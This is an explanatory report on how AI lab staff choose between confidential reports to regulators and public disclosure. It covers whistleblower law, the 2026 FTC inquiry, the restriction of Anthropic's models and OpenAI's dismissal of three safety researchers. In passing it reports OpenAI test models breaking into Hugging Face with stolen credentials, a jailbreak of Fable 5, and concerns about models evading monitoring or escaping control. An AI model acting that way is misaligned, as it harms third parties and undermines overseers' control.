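# Confidential reporting to regulators versus public disclosure by AI lab staff

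## Two routes for a warning, and what counts as a government acting

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are among the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Some staff at these companies come to think that their employer is creating a danger. They can report it confidentially to a public authority, or they can tell the public by resigning with an explanation, signing an open letter or talking to a reporter. Staff have done both since 2024. It is hard to establish which route is more likely to make a government act, because governments usually have several reasons for what they do and seldom publish all of them.

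Staff matter here because they run the safety tests on a model before its release, read the logs when an experiment goes wrong, and sit in the meetings where managers decide to go ahead. Governments see some of this, but mostly what companies show them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company spent weeks before that model's launch working with the US government and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, on attempts to break its safeguards. Such work gives governments access to a nearly finished product, but not to the arguments inside the company or to accidents that nobody has mentioned.

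In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were working through tens of thousands of potential security incidents, some previously undisclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, also wanted to know about such incidents and sent each company a document demand of more than 50 pages (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). An insider can save officials a lot of that work by telling them which document to ask for.

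### The two routes

A confidential report is information that an insider gives to a public authority, which keeps the report, and usually the reporter's name, private. For example, a cook in a school kitchen might call the food inspector about a broken freezer. A public disclosure is information that an insider gives to the public through a public resignation, an open letter, testimony or the press. The cook would make one by taking the story to the local paper.

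The two routes differ in who receives the warning. A cook who goes to a newspaper makes a public disclosure even if the newspaper withholds her name, while her report to an inspector is confidential even if the inspector knows who she is.

The possible recipients have different jobs:

- The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces securities law, so its interest is in whether a company has misled investors or broken the rules that protect them, and it runs a paid whistleblower programme.
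- The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports of serious AI incidents under SB 53, California's transparency law for the most advanced AI models.
- A state attorney general can investigate a company and sue it under consumer law, as a group of them did to OpenAI on 14 October 2026.
- An AI safety institute, such as UK AISI or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), employs people who can judge whether a technical claim holds up.
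- A legislator can question executives and draft bills, and may hear a worried employee in a private office or at an open hearing, so the same recipient can sit on either route.
- A journalist can put the matter before everyone, officials included.

Governments also learn about AI dangers from sources other than insiders acting on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI chose the wording and date of that announcement. On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the same break-in, using information that was public by then. Neither case was a staff disclosure, so both serve below only as comparisons.

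Officials have a reason to care who gives a warning. Walker reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting regulation that would shut out smaller competitors. An official who believes that will discount a warning from a chief executive. It is harder to suspect the same motive in an engineer who has just given up her salary to say the same thing, though officials may find other reasons to doubt her.

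### Five steps of state action

State action is anything a government does in response to a warning. It can range from taking notice to taking the model off the market, so it helps to grade the responses.

1. Attention. An official comments, listens or calls a meeting. On 29 September 2026 President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary pledge on safety systems. The meeting produced no movement towards new regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.
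2. Formal inquiry. An authority uses a legal power to demand information. In September 2025 the FTC announced orders to companies whose chatbots act as companions, asking what they had done to check the effects on children and teenagers.
3. Constraint on one company. In 2026 the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which kept its models out of the US military and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon.
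4. New law. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the plainest example.
5. Halt of a model's training or release. The nearest case is the federal restriction of June 2026 on two Anthropic models.

The grades are only in rough order. A mild transparency law may burden a developer far less than a ban aimed at that developer alone. The grades also don't account for motive. The "supply chain risk" label arose from a dispute over contract terms in which Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic has challenged the label in court.

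Some events do not fit a single step. A lawsuit by an attorney general constrains nobody until a judge issues an order, so it belongs with the formal inquiries until then. In October 2026 the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, announced an industry-wide mandate to notify the government of incidents at once and to remedy them. The mandate applies to every developer, as a law would, but it came from a task force rather than a legislature.

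### Three tests for crediting a disclosure

Suppose an employee resigns publicly in March and a regulator opens an inquiry in May. Her supporters will say she caused the inquiry. Three checks help decide whether she did.

The first is timing. The action has to come after the disclosure, counting from when officials began work, which may be long before they announced anything. Timing can rule out a disclosure as the cause, but an action that soon follows one is only weak evidence of a link, since in a busy year almost any event will closely follow another.

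The next consideration is whether the government's action concerns the same subject as the warning. If an employee warned about falsified test results and the regulator demands test results, the link is plausible. It is much less plausible if the regulator asks about children's privacy. The best evidence is an official citing the disclosure, though such explicit links are rare. When Florida's attorney general asked a court on 28 September 2026 for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, the request cited a two-day-old press report about the tens of thousands of potential incidents.

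The last and hardest check is whether the action would have happened anyway. Nobody can observe the same year without the resignation, but one can look for earlier plans, other complaints and other pressures on the same officials.

### The tests at work: the FTC inquiry

On 30 September 2026 an FTC spokesperson confirmed a New York Post report that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The dates do not fit well with the obvious explanation, that OpenAI's July announcement about Hugging Face triggered the investigation.

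Walker says in one sentence that the inquiry had been under way "for weeks" and that it predated OpenAI's disclosure. About ten weeks had passed since the disclosure, so both statements can be true only if "for weeks" means more than about ten weeks. ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* reports that a senior FTC official told the Post that Ferguson had launched the inquiry a few weeks earlier. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says it began "this summer", while Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, relays an account that it had been running for months. The Indian Express, carrying a New York Times story, more cautiously cites a source who said the FTC took "early steps" before the July disclosure. CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic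 and OpenAI*, a Reuters story, is more cautious still. In it, an official says only that Ferguson had concerns before the hack and that the hack made the matter more urgent.

These accounts are consistent if concern arose in the first half of the year, some preliminary work took place before late July, and the inquiry formally opened later in the summer. This is a reconstruction from anonymous sources, possibly the same one or two people talking to several newspapers, and an agency looks better if it saw the trouble coming. Still, if any of the "early steps" did happen, OpenAI's announcement cannot have started the inquiry, though it could have sped it up.

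The demands, which went out on 14 October, only partly match the events of the summer in content. Their coverage of security incidents and safeguards fits well, as does the plan to send a demand to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and that the labs had brought in to investigate their incidents. But Curi's source said that the agency also asked for marketing materials and documents on privacy policies. An agency whose legal power covers unfair and deceptive business practices routinely asks for such material, and these requests would fit an inquiry begun for other reasons.

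The FTC would probably have opened an inquiry into AI companies in 2026 even without the Hugging Face break-in. In 2023, under President Biden, it sent OpenAI a 20-page letter about its security practices and its handling of personal data. A 2024 inquiry into partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies followed, then the chatbot orders of 2025. By September 2026, Trump and people close to him were also citing the FTC and the Department of Justice as a reason the country could do without new AI rules, which gave the agency a motive to be seen using its existing powers. The company's announcement probably contributed to the 2026 inquiry's speed and its emphasis on rogue models.

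None of these press accounts traces the inquiry to a staff member. The inquiry also remains at the second step. The FTC has not said whether it found violations, and the official who spoke to the Post said the agency was not telling anyone to stop.

### Evidence from neither route: the June 2026 restriction

Governments also act on evidence that no insider supplied, and the strongest American action so far is a case of it.

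Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was a general-use version of Mythos, a model the company had limited to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic.

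*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes what happened next partly to luck. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding during a scheduled call with White House officials on an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Axios adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

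On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 down. Anthropic did not comply. Shortly after 5 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter placing the models under export controls, and by about 10 p.m. both were offline. Herrera and Nolan describe this as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

The order suspended access to the models only for foreign nationals, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, it switched the models off for everyone. The order was formally a constraint on one company, but its effect was to halt release, which is also what officials had first demanded, so it seems fairest to count it as a halt of release among the five steps. On 18 June the controls were still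 in place while the two sides worked on a deal.

The restriction easily passes the timing test, since Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter were about a day apart. The content also fits, although Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and left the company to work out which jailbreak was meant. Herrera and Nolan report that officials had demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

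The case is less clear on the third test. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic over its list of organisations with access to Mythos. The company had added about 50 names, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon is another possible factor, but David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, denied that it played any part. He said that the government acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to deal with the problem, Fortune (2026) reported. A reasonable guess is that Amazon's warning determined the date and form of the restriction, but that some restriction might well have come without it.

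One of the most drastic steps available to a government followed from a finding whose importance experts still disputed. Anthropic maintained that the technique had found only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the response seemed far out of line with the research. Officials disagreed, and one source familiar with their thinking spoke of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic.

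This case shows that officials can act quickly on a private warning, here a call to a senior official backed by a technical report. It is very weak evidence of how quickly they would act on a confidential report from a lab's own safety engineer. The researchers worked for Amazon, not Anthropic, and the man who passed on their finding was already in contact with the White House and ran a company with at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic. An engineer who fills in an agency's web form has none of that standing.

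### Why the known cases favour publicity

The public knows about Amazon's call only because people involved described it to reporters. Amazon would not discuss it. If those people had also kept quiet, outsiders would have seen an export-control letter that gave no details and would probably have attributed it to the Pentagon dispute.

The effects of a confidential report are generally hard to see from outside. When a report fails, the agency files it and nobody outside hears. When it succeeds, the agency opens an inquiry under its own name and has good reason to hide the source, since naming it would expose the person the agency promised to protect. Even the inquiry may stay hidden. The FTC published its 2025 chatbot orders itself, but its 2026 investigation was confidential until the Post found out about it. There is no sign that an insider's letter led to the "early steps" before July,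 but the press accounts would look the same if one had.

As an invented example, suppose insiders make 100 confidential reports, 30 of which lead to state action, and 20 public disclosures, 4 of which do. The confidential route works better, with a success rate of 30 per cent against 20. But if outsiders learn the origin of only one in ten of the confidential successes, they will count three successes for confidential reports and four for public disclosures, and wrongly conclude that publicity works better.

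Calculating success rates from the known cases can produce the opposite error. With the same numbers, the confidential route appears to succeed three times out of three, because the 70 reports that went nowhere are hidden, while the 16 public disclosures that went nowhere are all in newspaper archives. A few of the 70 may become public if the people who made them lose patience and go to the press. Those cases then seem to show that regulators ignore people, because there is no public record of how often regulators listened.

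## Check what the law protects before choosing a recipient

Most US employers may fire staff for any reason that no statute or contract forbids. An AI company can therefore usually fire an employee for disclosing information. She has legal protection only if a statute bars the company from punishing her for that disclosure. Lawyers call such a disclosure protected and the punishment retaliation.

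Before she tells anyone, she needs to know:

- whether the statute covers her, given her job and her contract
- whether it covers her subject, which often means whether anyone has broken a law
- whether it covers the person or body she plans to tell
- what she can get from a court or an agency if the company punishes her anyway

A statute protects a staff member only if it covers her, the subject of her disclosure and the recipient, however serious the danger. She has little control over the first two, but she can choose the recipient.

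### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code applies to employees in every industry. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing information that she has reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of the law. This protection covers disclosures to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over her, a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, or a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. She is still protected if she is reasonably mistaken about the violation.

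The section leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to attack models in search of weaknesses or run safety evaluations. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee.

Section 1102.5 also does not cover reports of dangers that involve no legal violation. Suppose an engineer finds that a model gives real help with making a pathogen, and her managers plan to release the model anyway. If no law forbids the release, section 1102.5 does not protect her when she tells the state attorney general.

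### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 gives AI companies new duties, so more of what they do can count as a violation. It also protects some staff who report a danger even when the company has broken no law.

The new duties help employees in every job. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it handles models that get around oversight inside the company. The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this, and it must report certain incidents to Cal OES. A company that skips a test promised in its framework therefore breaks California law, and any employee who tells a government agency about it can rely on section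 1102.5. LawAI notes that employees previously had no protection for correcting their company's statements about its safety framework, though the new protection covers only corrections made to the authorities.

These duties apply to few companies. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large one also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. In January 2026 LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. That count is probably out of date because of newer models.

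Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added to the Labor Code, protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" even if nobody has broken a law. It protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 lists four kinds of incident: harmful theft of or tampering with model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke this. LawAI points out that a broad reading of "covered employee" would include everyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one would include only part of the safety team, so a court may have to decide which applies.

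Under SB 53, the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack that a person directs with the model's help does not count, however large. LawAI adds that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and hundreds of deaths spread over several incidents might not either.

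The Hugging Face break-in shows how high this bar is. An employee who foresaw it could have warned of an unsupervised cyberattack, which is on the list, but she would also have needed reasonable cause to expect more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties. Few people would have predicted that from a test that went astray. She would have done better to check whether OpenAI had broken a commitment in its published framework.

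A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate the matter. She may also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The list doesn't include newspapers, private evaluators, or Cal OES. Section 1107.1 therefore doesn't protect a covered employee who warns Cal OES of a danger that breaks no law, although section 1102.5 would protect her if she reported a violation there. SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority," so it is unclear whether a single member of Congress counts.

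Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. If two or three monthly updates show no progress, the employee has a dated record to show an outside authority. LawAI compared the subsections and found that good faith is enough to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. If an employee reports a sincere suspicion without reasonable cause and someone identifies her, section 1107.1 may not protect her.

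Section 1107.1 is stronger once a case gets to court. The employee must show that her protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. She can ask for an injunction while the case runs, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her lawyers.

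California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for violating these whistleblower protections, which is 0.002 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Other breaches of SB 53 carry penalties of up to $1 million each. The damages and publicity from a retaliation suit are a greater threat to a company, but the employee has to sue.

### Who is covered in New York, the EU and the UK

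| Law | Who it covers | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Protected recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | No | Government agencies, public bodies holding an inquiry, managers, some colleagues |
| California, section 1107.1 (SB 53) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Only above the catastrophic threshold | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
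| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Yes | Supervisors and public bodies |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, the self-employed, shareholders, volunteers, trainees and job applicants, plus relatives and colleagues at risk of reprisal | Mostly no | Internal channels and designated authorities, the public only under conditions |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including agency staff and some contractors | Yes, if it endangers anyone's health or safety | Employers and listed regulators, others under stricter conditions |

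New York's law would suit many AI safety staff better than California's. It covers contractors, and LawAI notes that it protects a report of significant harm to a single person. But it generally requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger or a risk that managers will destroy evidence.

The EU directive protects the widest range of people. LawAI highlights its protection of relatives, which matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI and one can face retaliation for what the other reports. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law in listed fields, to which the EU's AI Act adds breaches of the Act itself.

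Which of these laws applies to an insider depends mainly on where she works and which law governs her contract. Two people on the same safety team, one in San Francisco and one in London, could send the same warning and have different rights.

### The "substantial and specific danger" standard in Congress

No general federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal government employees, and private-sector statutes mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Rule 21F-17, for instance, prohibits companies from hindering communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. In a June 2024 open letter, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

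Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to deal with this. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that the bill's most important feature is its standard, which protects someone who discloses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law.

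Congress took the phrase from the law on government employees, where it has been used for decades. Federal judges have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how bad it would be, and they have not required an imminent catastrophe. A general fear that AI will one day become uncontrollable would probably not qualify. An employee who knew that a particular model had escaped its test environment last week, and that nobody had fixed the flaw that let it out, would have a much better claim. SB 53 uses nearly the same words but ties them to a catastrophic risk, which makes it far harder to satisfy.

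According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill covers security vulnerabilities that could let someone steal AI technology or let a foreign entity acquire it. It also covers "AI violations", which can be breaches of federal law on AI or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. An employee would therefore benefit from describing both the danger and what the company did when it found out. The bill would allow six years to file a claim but, unlike the SEC's whistleblower programme, would offer no reward. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, add that it would bar contract clauses that force such disputes into private arbitration.

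In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed adding nearly the same text as the original bill to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes that act every year, so an amendment to it is more likely to get a vote than a standalone bill. Sayidali and colleagues praise the amendment for extending protection to contractors, although Legal 500 reports that the original bill also covers independent contractors.

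The other federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It has its own whistleblower provisions, which Sayidali and colleagues rate below Grassley's. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A company could argue that the override covers section 1107.1, and an employee could answer that the section regulates employment, not model development. Congress could settle this with a sentence in the final text. Otherwise, Californian staff might gain federal whistleblower protections but lose the state protection in section 1107.1.

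None of this had become law by early November 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. On 5 November Legal 500 still described the bill as pending. For now, an AI company employee in California has to rely on sections 1102.5 and 1107.1.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

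On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three researchers over confidential information they had allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams relayed the report the same day and named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on safety at OpenAI, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, examine internal records for that investigation.

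Their accounts differ from person to person:

- Korbak was the main technical contact for that outside investigation. In a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced, he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. It gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his months of internal warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.
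- Balesni said that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied it. He had been working on a commitment across several companies to keep AI reasoning readable, and the three wrote that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the Associated Press (2026).
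- Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said that she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. In Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by whistleblower advocates, her account is that she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes.

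The three published a joint letter on 8 October. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they denied being the source of a press leak about new model designs that are harder to monitor. They also wrote that they had dealt with outside organisations in coordination with board members and senior executives.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations,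 including that it keep its promise to embed outside auditors. METR declined to comment.

At the end of October, it came out that OpenAI had reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Disappearing messages are consistent with an attempt to hide a leak, but many people who work on security also use them routinely.

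Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, though a company may have good legal reasons to keep a personnel file private. The three have an interest in being believed, but they have made specific claims that OpenAI could rebut, and the company has answered in general terms.

### Would any statute protect contact with METR?

Suppose OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for how he talked to METR. The subject he raised might well qualify under section 1102.5, since OpenAI's agents had used stolen credentials to break into another company, and an employee could reasonably believe that this was illegal. But METR is a private non-profit, not a government agency or public body, and nobody there had authority over him, so the section would not cover his disclosure. Section 1107.1 and New York's section 740 would not cover it for the same reason. Legal 500 describes Grassley's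 bill as a safe way to bring concerns to the federal government, so it would probably not have covered METR either. The EU directive protects reports through a company's official reporting channel, but an evaluator invited to study an incident is not normally such a channel.

It makes no difference in California that OpenAI brought METR in, but British law is more generous. Under section 43C of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a disclosure to an outsider counts as a disclosure to the employer if the worker followed a procedure the employer had authorised. A researcher in London with Korbak's job could at least argue that her talks with METR followed such a procedure. OpenAI would answer, as it in effect already has, that she went outside it.

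Section 1102.5 would have protected any of the three who sent the same facts about the break-in to the Federal Trade Commission or the attorney general, provided they had reasonable cause to believe the facts showed a violation. The law gives more protection to an employee who reports to a regulator than to one who speaks frankly to an evaluator her employer invited in.

Korbak's stronger claim is based on his warnings inside the company. Managers are protected recipients under both California sections, and a researcher who worked on model safety and on the Hugging Face investigation is probably a covered employee. It would be harder to show that the law covers the subject of his warnings. He would need reasonable cause to believe that the loss of monitoring created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it broke a commitment in OpenAI's published framework. He would then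 have to show that his warnings contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI could reply that it had tolerated them for months. If he showed this, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway, and a court would see the evidence the company has kept private.

Wang's case is different because the reason she was given has nothing to do with METR. Reading an executive's email without authorisation could be an independent ground for dismissal, but its strength depends on whether a court believes she opened the message by accident. She had also signed a July petition in which more than a thousand AI company staff asked for slower development of the most advanced models, and according to the letter she had supplied the word "pacing" for it. Sections 1102.5 and 1107.1 do not protect signing a public petition, because it is not a disclosure to a recipient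 they cover, although California separately limits employers' power to punish political activity.

### The official response

On the day of the first report, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers" and promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency. The demand went out on 29 October with the backing of twenty House Democrats. They asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information and to keep the pause on its most capable models until independent oversight is in place. They also asked for answers by 13 November to 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

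The lawmakers also wrote in the letter, citing The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August answer to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention this exchange.

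On the five-step scale, the letter counts as attention. Members of Congress can ask a company questions, but a letter from individual members does not compel it to answer. The dismissals prompted the letter, since the members who wrote it said so, and it followed within a month. The cause is clearer than for the FTC inquiry, but the letter is a much weaker action. Press reports and the researchers' own posts reached Casar, and nobody has described a confidential report to him.

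### What the dismissals do to other people's willingness to speak

The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal at OpenAI until that week. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Former OpenAI staff quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* also expected a chilling effect.

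This testimony comes from one side of the dispute, and nobody has measured the effect. thezvi notes that people still at OpenAI had not commented. They may be afraid, but staff at most companies would keep quiet about a colleague's dismissal, and OpenAI's lawyers may have advised them to.

The case will probably still make researchers somewhat more guarded with evaluators, because it left the rules unclear. If OpenAI had published what the three did wrong, others could avoid doing it. Without that, researchers have to guess what they may tell an evaluator, and the safest choice is to say less. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Publishing such rules would take little effort and would remove much of the uncertainty, even if the company never explained the dismissals.

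Colleagues also had earlier cases to go by. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner later gave his own account, which thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*. He said that after a major security incident he shared a memo with the board on protecting model weights and other secrets from espionage, especially by China, and that human resources gave him an official warning for it. He also said that before his dismissal he was questioned about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch.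 The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

Aschenbrenner's memo illustrates how much SB 53 has changed. In 2024 no law obviously prohibited weak security against spies, so section 1102.5 would have given him little protection. Theft of model weights still fits poorly into SB 53's list of catastrophic risks, which is based on what a model does rather than who steals it. But SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it secures unreleased weights, and to comply with that framework. If Aschenbrenner wrote the same memo now and could point to a security promise in its framework that OpenAI was breaking, he would be reporting a violation of California law to people with authority over him, and the law would protect him.

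The protection would still do little for someone who does not want to spend years in court. It applies after the employee has been fired and has lost her salary and badge, and a $10,000 fine won't deter a company. An employee with savings and a good reputation can take that risk more easily than one whose visa depends on her job. Warnings from current staff may therefore come disproportionately from people who could manage if they lost their jobs.

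Fear may also change which route staff take. If they stop talking to outside evaluators, they can still report confidentially to an authority, which the statutes protect, or go public, which the statutes mostly don't protect. Staff who have already decided to resign have less to fear from retaliation and may prefer to go public. Those who want to keep their jobs have a strong legal reason to report to the attorney general instead, if they know they can. SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either through a workplace notice or in writing every year.

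From 1 January 2027 the attorney general must also publish an annual report with anonymised totals of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The figures will be hard to interpret, since a low number could mean that staff are afraid, don't know about the law, or have little to report. But if staff at the large labs do report to the attorney general after October 2026, these figures are the most likely place to see it.

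## Complaining to the SEC about OpenAI's exit agreements

California's first figures on reports from AI staff are not due until 2027, but a 2024 complaint to the SEC is an earlier example of what happens after an insider writes to an authority. It concerned the agreements that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. One or more anonymous people had submitted it by 1 July 2024, about six weeks after the press reported the same grievance.

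### Vox reports on the agreements

OpenAI staff, like those at many start-ups, receive much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company. Equity vests once an employee has worked long enough to earn it, and people generally assume the company cannot then take it back.

On 17 May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement, which Piper had seen, barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke its terms, could lose vested equity that was probably worth millions of dollars.

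Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI without signing its exit agreement. He said he quit because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it neared artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can. He also confirmed that refusing to sign meant giving up his equity, which he estimated at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but he still could not reveal its secrets because he had promised confidentiality when he joined.

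OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the next day. He acknowledged a provision on "potential equity cancellation", said that OpenAI had never used it, and apologised for not having known about it. On 22 May Vox published documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. A termination letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested equity, and in two cases the papers expired after seven days. Incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023, which Altman had signed, let OpenAI cut a dismissed employee's holding to zero at its own discretion. His signature does not prove that he knew, because executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause.

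The documents also showed that when one former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI told him it would shut him out of future share sales. Staff at a private company can usually sell shares only when the company organises a sale, so carrying out this threat could make his equity nearly worthless without cancelling any of it.

On 23 May, six days after the first story, OpenAI told its former staff in a memo that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, according to CNBC. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this freed a majority of former employees. The exception was anyone whose clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* later noted that few people had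 publicly confirmed their release, though recipients of the memo had no duty to do so.

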